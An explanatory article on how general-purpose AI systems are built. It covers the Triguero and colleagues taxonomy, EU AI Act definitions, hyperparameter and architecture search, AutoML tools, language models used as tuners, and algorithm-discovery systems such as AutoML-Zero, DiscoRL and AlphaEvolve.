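# AI-Powered AI and Single Foundation Models as Routes to General-Purpose Systems

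## The taxonomy and the terms behind it

General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks, including, to some degree, tasks its builders never trained it for. Fixed-purpose or "narrow" AI is built and trained for one task, such as filtering spam. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) gives an example from policing, where the same general-purpose model can draft an email and summarise a witness statement, and each new use requires only a new written instruction.

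Researchers have pursued general-purpose AI in two ways. Some use one AI to design another or help it learn. Others train a single model on so many tasks, or on such broad data, that it handles a wide range of work without a second AI. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) based their classification on this division in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, calling the first approach "AI-powered AI" and the second "single-model". The journal *Information Fusion* published the survey in March 2024 with a new subtitle about societal implications and governance (Triguero, Molina and colleagues, 2024).

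Triguero and colleagues were motivated partly by confusion over terms. Many writers use "general-purpose AI", "generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or sound) and "foundation model" (a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) as if they were synonyms. Triguero and colleagues hold that generative AI and foundation models are only part of general-purpose AI. The confusion has persisted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a 2023 review of 28 academic and policy definitions by The Future Society, a non-profit, which found no convergence and the same mixing of terms.

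### Some terms from machine learning

A *task* is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as sorting photographs into cars and motorbikes. One collection of data can support several tasks, since the same photographs could also be used to guess the year a vehicle was made. A *model* is the program that does the task. It computes an output (the word "car") from an input (the photograph) and its *parameters*, which are numbers inside the model. *Training* means adjusting those numbers, usually a little at a time over many examples, until the outputs are right often enough.

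*Hyperparameters* are settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the size of each adjustment. Much of AI-powered AI began as a way to have a program choose them instead of a person. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the legal definitions in the EU's AI Act, also distinguishes these settings from the ones a system learns. Training data are used to fit the system's "learnable parameters", validation data help tune the "non-learnable" ones, and testing data provide an independent check before the system goes on the market.

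In the simplest kind of training, people supply the right answer for every example. In *reinforcement learning*, the system instead acts and receives a score for the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This method suits games and robots.

*Pretraining* is a long initial round of training on broad data. Nobody could label all of that data by hand, so developers mostly rely on *self-supervision*, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, developers can hide a word in a sentence, have the model guess it, and compare the guess with the hidden word. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round afterwards on data from one particular task. Triguero and colleagues give the example of a language model fine-tuned on film reviews to classify each one as positive or negative. This works because of *transfer*, in which what a model learned on one task helps it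 with another. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms.

### Tasks now and tasks later

In the survey's formal setting, a system has *N* tasks, T₁ to T_N, at time *t*. Builders of a fixed-purpose system consider one task at a time, normally with plenty of data, and carry nothing over from other tasks. When they consider several tasks at once, the system may exploit what the tasks have in common. At a later time *t* + Δ*t*, a further *K* tasks, T_{N+1} to T_{N+K}, may arrive, possibly with very little data.

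A closed-world system only ever faces its original *N* tasks. For example, a developer might train one model jointly to judge the sentiment of a film review and to name the film's genre. To add Spanish translation, the developer must gather translation data and usually retrain the whole model. An open-world system faces new tasks after training and must reuse earlier knowledge to handle them. The usual example is a large language model, which a developer can later adapt into a sentiment classifier with a modest set of reviews.

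Closed-world and open-world systems differ only in whether new tasks can arrive. Open-world systems often face scarce data and show unexpected abilities, but Triguero and colleagues require neither. A system that adapts to changing data, such as spammers' new vocabulary, is therefore still closed-world if its tasks stay the same. Many programs for automated machine learning (AutoML), which choose an algorithm and its settings for whatever task they are given, can count as open-world even though they usually need ample data for each new task.

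### The definition and its four marks

The survey defines a general-purpose system as an "advanced AI system" that can do several different tasks well. How able and how autonomous such a system is then depends on four characteristics:

- it adapts to, or performs well on, new tasks that arise later;
- it shows competence in domains for which nobody intentionally and specifically trained it;
- it learns from limited data;
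- it acknowledges its own limitations, and does so proactively, in order to improve.

Systems can have these four marks to varying degrees, and none is required. A closed-world system that does three known tasks well and has none of the marks still qualifies, and the survey treats it as the simplest form. The definition is deliberately broad. An earlier proposal by Carlos Gutierrez and colleagues had covered systems that can accomplish "or be adapted to accomplish" a range of tasks, including some outside their training. Simeon Campos and Romain Laurent then cut the words about adaptation and required the tasks to be "valuable", arguing that a small language model fine-tuned for translation can do little except translate and so poses minimal risk. Triguero and colleagues accept the point about safety but reject the narrower wording, because a definition limited to the riskiest models would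 exclude most of the research they want to connect.

The survey uses "advanced" inconsistently. The definition implies that every general-purpose system is advanced, but elsewhere the survey reserves the word for systems with the fourth mark: they diagnose their own weaknesses, know how confident to be in an answer, and ask for feedback when they need it. According to the survey, no existing system had that level of autonomy in 2023. Language models in particular could confidently state falsehoods instead of acknowledging their limits.

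Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is further along the same scale. The survey describes it as the ability to perform any task as efficiently and intelligently as a human being. It lists initiative, consciousness, complex reasoning, a grasp of causes and curiosity about new tasks as things an advanced general-purpose system would still lack. Reasoning can be tested on a benchmark, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, so the upper boundary of the general-purpose category is much vaguer than the lower one. The practical benefit of the term "general-purpose" is that it can apply to existing systems at various levels before anyone settles what AGI is.

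### The tree

| Branch | Group | Leaf | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-powered AI | Design | Hyperparameter optimisation | A search program picks the settings of a known algorithm |
| AI-powered AI | Design | Automated algorithm selection | A program picks the algorithm too, often along with the steps that prepare the data |
| AI-powered AI | Design | Algorithm construction | A program builds a new algorithm out of low-level components |
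| AI-powered AI | Enrichment | Discovering new behaviours | Helper methods let a model adapt to a changing environment without losing old skills |
| AI-powered AI | Enrichment | Data generation | One model makes training examples or practice environments for another |
| AI-powered AI | Enrichment | Learning to learn | One model extracts from many tasks a way for another to pick up a new task quickly |
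| AI-powered AI | Enrichment | Active learning | A system selects the examples it most needs answers to, and asks for them |
| AI-powered AI | Enrichment | Cooperative and collective learning | Several models divide the work or pool what they learn |
| Single model | None | Multi-task learning | One model trains on several tasks at once and shares knowledge among them |
| Single model | None | Foundation models | One model trains on very broad data and then adapts to new tasks |

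In the AI-powered branch, we can call the improving system the *outer algorithm* and the system it improves the *inner model*. The leaves under design differ in how much the outer algorithm decides. Suppose the job is again to sort film reviews. A hyperparameter optimiser looks for good settings for a neural network that a person has already chosen. An algorithm selector also decides whether to use a neural network or a decision tree, and perhaps how to turn the words into numbers beforehand. A program that constructs algorithms assembles the learning procedure itself from basic mathematical operations. Enrichment keeps the inner model's design unchanged and improves the conditions under which it learns, for instance by giving it more data or finding it partners.

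The survey uses the term "AI" broadly. Many of its outer algorithms are search procedures such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to guess which settings to try next. Few people would call such a procedure an AI on its own. The survey focuses on machine learning and treats optimisation as part of it, and a narrower definition would leave considerably fewer methods in the AI-powered branch. Active learning also fits the "AI-powered" label poorly, because a person usually answers the system's questions.

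Each leaf of the taxonomy names a technique that can lead towards generality, but using the technique does not by itself make a system general-purpose. Tuning hyperparameters for one dataset, for example, is fixed-purpose work. Triguero and colleagues count it towards generality when the search covers several tasks or applies what worked on earlier tasks to a new one. Most federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their raw data, also serves a single task.

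The authors add qualifications of their own. They do not intend a sharp separation between categories, they expect some systems to belong to several at once, and they think that such overlap can be desirable. Putting a method in the single-model branch implies nothing about its abilities either; it means that the method, as researchers first conceived it, does not need an additional AI. (The computer scientist Jeff Clune draws a neighbouring line, between building general AI by hand and building algorithms that would generate it.)

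The survey firmly states that foundation models are a subset of general-purpose systems. Its example of a general-purpose system that isn't a foundation model is AutoML-Zero, a program that searches for new learning algorithms on a set of tasks without pretraining or fine-tuning. The subset claim does not quite hold, though, because the survey also classes image generators such as Stable Diffusion as foundation models and allows that a model that only makes images may not be general-purpose.

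Foundation models also do not count as "advanced", because they lack a dependable way of recognising what they do not know. Triguero and colleagues write that developers should combine them with other methods, such as active learning, to reach that level. Elsewhere they recommend learning to learn and continual learning, in which a system takes on a stream of new tasks without forgetting old ones. They are therefore advising developers to join the two branches. They base this advice on an argument about what each method contributes, and their survey contains no experiment that compares a combined system with a foundation model alone.

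### How the group reused the tree

A larger team that included all five authors soon used half of the tree in *Evolutionary Computation for the Design and Enrichment of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024). The paper drops the single-model branch and keeps the eight AI-powered leaves, with evolutionary computation as the outer algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes variants by altering and recombining them, and retains the ones that score best. *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* published the journal version under the same title in January 2025 (Molina, Poyatos and colleagues, 2025).

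A table sorts twenty published systems by the design leaves and by closed or open world. Fifteen are closed-world: seven under hyperparameter optimisation, six under algorithm selection and two under algorithm construction. All five open-world systems are under hyperparameter optimisation. Poyatos and colleagues found no evolutionary work on selecting or constructing algorithms for an open world, and they offer a plausible reason. Evolution selects by a score that comes from data about the task, and a task that has only just appeared has hardly any data. These findings date from mid-2024 and cover only one family of outer algorithms.

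The same survey concedes that the closed-world achievements so far each deal with a single task, which would make them fixed-purpose under the group's own definition. One exception in its table is A-MFEA-RL, which evolves networks for several reinforcement-learning environments together. This is a weakness in the scheme, because the closed-world column mostly lists methods that might lead to general-purpose systems rather than the systems themselves.

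These researchers still use the vocabulary. An IEEE task force on general-purpose AI systems lists a winter school in Granada in February 2026, hosted by Triguero and Herrera, and a workshop there that May.

### What the law wants from a definition

The EU's AI Act also defines general-purpose AI, but it does so to establish which companies owe which duties. Companies must therefore be able to tell from the wording whether it applies to them. Recital 97 of the Act says the definition should be based on "key functional characteristics" to provide legal certainty. An overly broad definition creates a problem in law that it does not create in a survey. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) warns that including narrow systems would subject their makers to onerous procedures for simple and predictable products. An early draft of the Act drew this objection because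 its definition would have covered ordinary image or speech recognition.

The European Commission's copy of the AI Act, as of May 2026, describes a general-purpose AI *model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. A general-purpose AI *system* is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. These definitions centre on capability, although *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the wording also refers to self-supervision and scale, which concern how developers make a model rather than what it can do.

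"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That much computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. A model can meet these criteria without qualifying, or qualify without meeting them, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

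The same system can therefore be general-purpose under one definition but not the other. A large model that only generates images from text meets the Commission's indicative test, but Triguero and colleagues doubt that it is general-purpose. An AutoML program that builds a new classifier for every task it receives clearly fits in their taxonomy. Under the Act, however many tasks it could handle, it would be a general-purpose AI system only if it ran on a general-purpose model.

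## AI that tunes and assembles other AI models

Hyperparameter optimisation, automated algorithm selection and neural architecture search (automated search for the structure of a neural network) all use two nested loops. The outer loop picks a configuration, which is a complete set of hyperparameters and other design choices, and the inner loop trains a model with it. The outer loop measures the model's error on validation data, which was not used in training, and uses the result to pick the next configuration. When the budget runs out, the developer keeps the configuration with the lowest validation error.

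### Tuning for one task or for several

Let λ be a configuration and Λ the set of configurations on offer. On task *i*, the inner loop finds the parameters *w* with the lowest training loss Lᵢ, and the outer algorithm sees only the validation error Vᵢ of the result:

wᵢ(λ) = argmin over w of Lᵢ(w, λ)

Eᵢ(λ) = Vᵢ(wᵢ(λ))

("Argmin" means the value that makes the expression after it smallest.) Tuning for task *i* alone means finding the λ in Λ that minimises Eᵢ(λ). Tuning one configuration for N tasks means minimising the average instead:

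λ* = argmin over λ in Λ of (1/N) · [E₁(λ) + … + E_N(λ)]

Testing each value of E requires a whole training run, which can take seconds or days. Researchers therefore measure a search by how many trials or hours it needs.

Suppose a developer has tried three settings on two tasks and recorded these errors:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 18% | 19% |
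| C | 25% | 12% | 18.5% |

Setting A is best for task 1 and setting C is best for task 2. If both tasks must share a setting, C is best by a small margin. Using a separate setting for each task instead would lower the average error to 11%.

Faced with a third task, a developer who had tuned only on task 1 would know that A suits task 1, but not where else it works. A developer with the whole table can do better, provided they can tell which old task the new one resembles. If it resembles task 1, the search should start from A, even though A has the worst average of the three.

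We can choose a starting point even when we aren't certain which earlier task the new one resembles. Let *p* be the probability that the new task behaves like task 1, and suppose that otherwise it behaves like task 2. The expected error is 30 − 20*p* for A and 12 + 13*p* for C, so A is the better start once *p* passes 6/11, or about 55%. B is never the best choice. With no evidence either way, *p* is one half and C is the sensible default. Average error on past tasks is therefore of some use in choosing a start for a new task, but a record of results combined with a measure of similarity is more useful.

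Further tuning is unreliable when the new task has little data, because a bad setting can score well by chance on a handful of validation examples.

### Bayesian optimisation

The simplest outer algorithm is random search, which draws configurations blindly and keeps the best. Bayesian optimisation learns from earlier trials instead. In 2015, Feurer, Klein and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, described the method as a cycle, which goes like this once the search has a few results to start from:

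1. Fit a cheap statistical model, the *surrogate*, to the configurations tried so far and their errors. For any untried configuration, the surrogate gives a predicted error and a margin of uncertainty.
2. Use those predictions to score untried configurations by how much a trial of each promises to gain, and choose the one with the highest score.
3. Train the inner model with that configuration and measure its validation error.
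4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1.

The scoring step must balance exploring new regions against refining those already known to be good. A common score is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best error so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best error so far is 18%. The surrogate predicts 17% for one candidate, give or take 1 point, and 19% for another, give or take 6. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for the first candidate and 1.9 for the second. The search tries the second candidate, despite its worse prediction, because it has a fair chance of doing much better than predicted.

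Gaussian-process surrogates, which assume that similar settings give similar errors, work best with a few numerical hyperparameters. Surrogates made from decision trees work better with many hyperparameters and either-or choices. SMAC, for example, uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Another common method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), estimates where good and bad settings tend to lie and samples from the promising regions.

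### Choosing the algorithm as well

A developer could compare algorithms at their default settings, choose the winner, and then tune it. The trouble is that tuning can change the ranking. A support vector machine, for instance, may look poor at its defaults and beat everything else once its settings are right. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, therefore searched for the algorithm and its settings together. Given algorithms A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴿ⁾, each with its own set of possible settings Λ⁽ʲ⁾, the problem is

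(A*, λ*) = argmin over j and λ in Λ⁽ʲ⁾ of (1/K) · Σₖ L(A⁽ʲ⁾ with λ, Dₖ train, Dₖ valid)

The sum comes from *cross-validation*, in which the program splits the data into K parts, trains K times with a different part held out each time, and averages the K errors. The choice of algorithm is now another hyperparameter, and the others depend on it. For example, a decision tree's depth setting is irrelevant if the program has picked a different method.

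Auto-WEKA searched over 27 basic classifiers, 10 "meta-methods" that wrap around other classifiers, 2 ways of combining several models, and methods for deciding which columns of the data to use. Feurer and colleagues counted 786 hyperparameters in total. Thornton and colleagues tested Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets and found that it often did much better than standard selection and tuning methods. But it started from scratch on each dataset, without using what it had found on earlier ones.

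### Starting from settings that suited similar data

Auto-sklearn, built by Feurer and colleagues, added the missing memory of earlier searches. Its search space was smaller, with 15 classifiers, 18 methods for preparing data and 110 hyperparameters in all. The team ran SMAC in advance for 24 hours on each of 140 public datasets and stored the best configuration for each. They also described each dataset with 38 numbers, called *meta-features*, such as how many rows and classes it has and how skewed its values are.

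Given a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers and ranks the 140 old datasets by distance, which is the sum of the differences between their numbers and the new dataset's. It tries the stored configurations of the 25 nearest datasets, then uses the results to start Bayesian optimisation. This is the table of A, B and C on a larger scale, with the meta-features as the evidence about *p*. Trying stored configurations quickly gives a decent start but can't fine-tune it, so auto-sklearn leaves that to Bayesian optimisation, which would be slow to start on its own in such a large space.

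Auto-sklearn also keeps the models it trains and combines them into an ensemble, repeatedly adding whichever model most improves the combined predictions, up to 50 members. Feurer and colleagues report that the memory and the ensembles each improved performance substantially. Without either, the system beat Auto-WEKA on 6 of the same 21 datasets, tied on 12 and lost on 3, so the search space alone gave it only a modest advantage.

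According to *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of AutoML systems, the second version of auto-sklearn stopped looking up the most similar datasets and instead tries a fixed portfolio of configurations on every dataset. In the small example, trying both A and C finds the 10% setting if the new task is like task 1 and the 12% setting if it is like task 2, so one extra trial makes the description of the dataset unnecessary. The portfolio still carries knowledge from old tasks, because the developers chose configurations that had worked on them. The new version relied so heavily on this knowledge that *AMLB* could not give it a "clean" evaluation.

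### Searching for the structure of a network

In neural architecture search, the configuration specifies how many layers a network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google popularized the field with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their outer algorithm was a neural network, called the controller, that described another network one choice at a time. The inner loop trained that second network to classify small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. The second network's validation accuracy determined the controller's reward, so the controller became more likely to describe accurate networks. The search trained 12,800 networks and used 800 graphics processors at once. The best network had a test error of 3.65%, about the same as the best human designs of the time.

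Later methods needed far less computation, mainly because they let candidate networks share parameters instead of training each from scratch. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search itself contributed by drawing networks at random from search spaces other researchers had used. Random search with early stopping, which abandons weak candidates before their training ends, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on both an image and a language benchmark. Random search with shared parameters did better still.

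Controlled studies over the next year mostly supported them. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), found that leading methods did about as well on average as random choice, and that sharing parameters among candidate networks distorted their ranking. Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight methods on five datasets in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020). Many did little better than the average randomly drawn network, and tricks in the final training often mattered more than the architecture. People had already designed search spaces in which most networks were good, so there was little room for the search to improve on a random choice.

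Architecture search can still work. Chris Ying, Aaron Klein and colleagues trained every network in a space of about 423,000 for *NAS-Bench-101* (2019), so that anyone could look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it. Evolution and some forms of Bayesian optimisation beat random search there once they had made enough trials to learn from. But a good result is no evidence for the search method until someone has run random search in the same space with the same budget and training.

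### Language models as the outer algorithm

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about which settings work for which models, information that a Bayesian optimiser starts without. El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *In-context meta-learning with large language models for automated model and hyperparameter selection*, used a language model to do the job of auto-sklearn's memory. They gave it descriptions of a new dataset and of earlier ones, along with the configurations recommended for the earlier ones. On 22 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, this worked better than describing only the new dataset, and better than the conventional tuners they tried.

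In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can also replace the search. They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each to tune a language model of about 50 million parameters, and repeated every run three times. Each trial lasted five minutes. The score was bits per byte, which measures how badly the tuned model predicts text, so lower is better. All the methods started from a configuration that scored about 0.991.

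With a fixed menu of 14 hyperparameters, the classical methods clearly performed better. TPE reached 0.9768 and random search 0.9873, while an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, barely changed the score, ending at 0.9904. Two other language-model methods proposed configurations that ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, even though their input included the record of earlier crashes. Random search ran out of memory about as often (56%), and TPE did so in only 11% of trials.

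The language model did much better when it could rewrite the training code itself. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 this way. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it still fell short of TPE, but the result is better read as a tie, because the gap of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between runs (0.0019 for TPE and 0.0027 for Opus). They also left out the time the language models took to generate their answers, which favours the language models.

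The best result came from Centaur, which combines a language model with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples configurations around a moving centre and learns which directions improve results. On 30% of trials, the language model is given the state of the search and may replace the configuration CMA-ES proposes. In one case it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. With Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902, so CMA-ES had to generate most of the proposals.

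*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) attributes one apparent strength of language models, their quick start, to a default configuration that people had written into the program. On eight tabular datasets, the paper's language-model tuner had 88.7% accuracy after one trial, against 83.7% for random search, but that trial used the default, before the language model had proposed anything. The model's own proposals added 0.4 points over the full 12 trials and nothing on held-out test data. When random search started from the same default, the language model's lead was 0.2 points after two trials and gone after five. Like C in the small example, the default stores what people learned from earlier tasks, and any search can use it.

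Fair comparison also depends on which trial counts. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, built 30 tuning tasks from published research code and allowed five trials on each. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting configuration and 1 means matching a reference result, usually a published one. Their main ranking uses the last trial. They also report the best of the five, which is what someone tuning a model would normally keep:

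| Method | Last trial | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Random search has no reason to finish on a good configuration, so scoring its last trial penalises it for something that doesn't matter in practice. When methods are ranked by their best trial, random search beats Qwen3-32B and the other small open models, and is too close to GPT-5.5 to say confidently which is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still leads. The agents also had information that the classical methods lacked, including the training logs, and Huai and colleagues ran the commercial models only once. Five trials are too few for a fair test of Bayesian optimisation, because TPE, a Bayesian method, samples at random for its first ten trials by default in Optuna, a popular tuning library.

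Two further experiments suggest that a language model's contribution comes from what it already knows about training neural networks. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) used 48 artificial optimisation problems with five variables each, where such knowledge is no help. The open model gpt-oss-120b beat CMA-ES on 11 of them with 50 steps, and on only 9 with 100. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tuned the training of a real language model. A language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE did no better than 0.9808 in 30 trials. Both methods started from the same configuration, so the quick start can't have come from a better default, though the comparison covers only one training set-up.

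The results favour language models when there are few trials and the problem resembles ones people have written about. Classical search catches up as the number of trials grows, almost immediately on small tabular problems. Code editing is the least settled case, because the language model improved considerably with scale and can make changes outside a fixed set of options.

### A general procedure and a general model

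Auto-sklearn's procedure is general in that it can handle any task that fits its format, but each run produces a narrow model. A run on loan records produces a model that only classifies loans. Medical questions require another model, produced by a separate run on medical records.

Whether this makes auto-sklearn a general-purpose system depends on what "performing a task" means. A user who gets a working classifier for every dataset may not care how many models were used. But Triguero and colleagues hold that an expert who applies one technique to many datasets, retuning it a little each time, is still doing fixed-purpose AI, and Auto-WEKA automates that expert's work. They are also willing to count AutoML programs as open-world, which is hard to reconcile with this view.

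A stricter test is whether experience with earlier tasks makes the system better at the next one. Auto-sklearn passes this test and Auto-WEKA doesn't, but even auto-sklearn carries over very little. It records which kinds of classifier suited which shapes of data, but it doesn't transfer learned parameters, so a model that sorts film reviews can't use what a spam filter learned about suspicious wording. Each new task needs its own labelled data and training runs, and people still decide what the search may choose from and what counts as an error. Within those limits, auto-sklearn is a general-purpose tool for building models.

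The narrowness comes from the inner model and the task, not from tuning itself. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the inner model was a very small language model, but the same loop could tune the training of a much larger one. The outer algorithm would then help produce a general model, but that model's breadth would come from its training data.

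## AI that writes new learning algorithms and code

Unlike a hyperparameter tuner, which chooses among options that people have listed in advance, the outer algorithm in algorithm construction searches over programs and can find a learning procedure that nobody listed. Ferreira and colleagues took a step toward this by letting a language model rewrite training code.

Such a search can make a component faster, raise a system's score on the benchmark that guided the search, or widen the system's competence so that it does better on tasks the search never used. A higher benchmark score is easy to mistake for wider competence, so researchers have to test the result in environments, programming languages or models from outside the search.

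### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve whole learning algorithms from very simple parts. Their programs could use 65 operations of the kind people learn by high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector (a list of numbers). The team left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Each program has three functions:

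- *Setup* runs once and puts starting values into memory.
- *Predict* reads an example and writes an answer, without access to the correct one.
- *Learn* then reads the correct answer and can change what is in memory.

During training, Predict and Learn alternate, one example at a time. Only Predict runs on the validation data, so it depends on what Setup and Learn have left in memory.

A simple learning algorithm fits this template. Suppose Setup stores the weights (0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, and Predict multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. For the input (1, 2), the prediction is 0. If the correct answer is 5, Learn computes the error, 5, multiplies it by the learning rate to get 0.5, multiplies the input by 0.5 to get (0.5, 1), and adds the result to the weights. For the same input, Predict now gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, which halves the error. Learn needs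 only four instructions for this, which the search has to find.

The search starts with a population of empty programs and repeats four steps:

1. Draw ten programs at random and pick the one with the best score.
2. Copy it, usually with a random change: insert or delete an instruction, alter one part of an instruction, or replace all the instructions in one function.
3. Score the copy by its median accuracy across the search tasks.
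4. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest program.

Good programs are very rare in this space. Real and colleagues first made the search easier by fixing program lengths and allowing only the necessary operations. Even then, only about one in ten million random programs beat a hand-designed method at linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and random search found nothing on harder ones. In architecture search, by contrast, random search is hard to beat.

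The team then generated data with a small neural network and checked whether evolution could recover the network from the data. When the search used a single task, the winning program had the network's weights written into it as constants, so it could not learn another task. With as many as 100 tasks, each needing different weights, evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The team had restricted the operations to those that such a network needs, which makes the result less surprising. But it still shows why the number of tasks matters, because a search over one task can succeed without finding a way to learn.

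The main experiments removed that restriction. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images, such as two kinds of object from CIFAR-10 or two handwritten digits from MNIST. Each collection has ten classes, which give 45 pairs. The team used 36 pairs for the search and 9 to choose among the best programs it found. They reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers to save time. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program did better on the unused pairs than a hand-designed two-layer neural network.

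The best program added noise to its inputs, gave every update the same size, and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Real and colleagues tested it on full-size CIFAR-10 images and on three collections that had played no part in the search:

| Two-class images from | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
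| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet (reduced size) | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The gain therefore carried over to new images, but only in comparison with simple models. The search space could not express convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole picture and was the basis of the best image networks of the time. The transfer also took human work because some evolved programs computed a setting from an expression that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but a bad one elsewhere. The researchers had to find and replace those lines by hand.

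Evolution also adapted algorithms to the kind of task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that adds noise inside the network, a known defence against memorising the data. None of the 30 comparison runs with 800 examples did. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

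In reinforcement learning, an *update rule* determines how an agent changes its parameters after seeing what its actions led to. People normally write the rule as an equation. Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the equation with a neural network, the *meta-network*, in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025). They named the result DiscoRL.

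An agent usually makes predictions whose meaning its designers have fixed, such as how much reward an action will bring. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards, and puts out a loss, the quantity that the agent's training tries to reduce. At first the meta-network's parameters are random, so its advice is useless. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same meta-network, and the program then works out which changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better. In simplified form, with θᵢ for the parameters of agent *i* and η for those of the meta-network, the two loops are:

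θᵢ ← θᵢ − a · (gradient of the loss L_η with respect to θᵢ)

η ← η + b · (gradient, with respect to η, of the updated agents' average reward)

Here *a* and *b* are step sizes. AutoML-Zero has to try random changes and see which help, whereas DiscoRL can calculate how to change η to increase the reward, because the reward depends on the agent's parameters, which depend on η.

The drawback is that the rule is a large set of numbers instead of a few readable lines of code. Oh and colleagues could still study it from outside, and they found that the predictions without assigned meanings carried information about upcoming events, including large rewards and how random the agent's behaviour would soon be.

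To test transfer, the team first discovered a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train agents on two collections that had played no part in its discovery. These were ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the discovery process to produce Disco103. The final test used Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that had not been used to discover either rule. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beats or competes with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that performance improves as the discovery process uses more, and more varied, environments. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used during discovery.

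This is good evidence that the rule is general, but little evidence that the agents are. Oh and colleagues describe the tests on ProcGen and DMLab-30 as "zero-shot" because the rule needed no further adjustment. Each new agent still starts untrained and must learn its game from its own experience. An agent that has learned Sokoban with DiscoRL can't play NetHack. DiscoRL resembles auto-sklearn in this respect, though it carries over a whole update rule, which is far more than a list of settings that worked before.

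It is less clear whether a neural network is the best form for such a rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to a "severe lack of comparison" in earlier work on learning these algorithms from data. Without such comparisons, DiscoRL's results can't show whether another approach would have found an equally good rule with fewer resources.

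### Language models that propose the changes

Most of AutoML-Zero's random edits break the program, so it has to test an enormous number of them. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose edits that are more likely to work. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve on this idea. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a coding agent for open scientific problems and for improving computing infrastructure.

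A user supplies a description of the problem, a working but usually naive program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop that follows:

1. The system draws earlier programs from a database and instructions from a pool of prompts.
2. Language models use them to write a modified program.
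3. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores the new program.
4. If the program is correct and ranks highly, the system adds it to the database.

A search that kept only the top scorers could soon fill up with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve reduces this risk by evolving separate populations side by side, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

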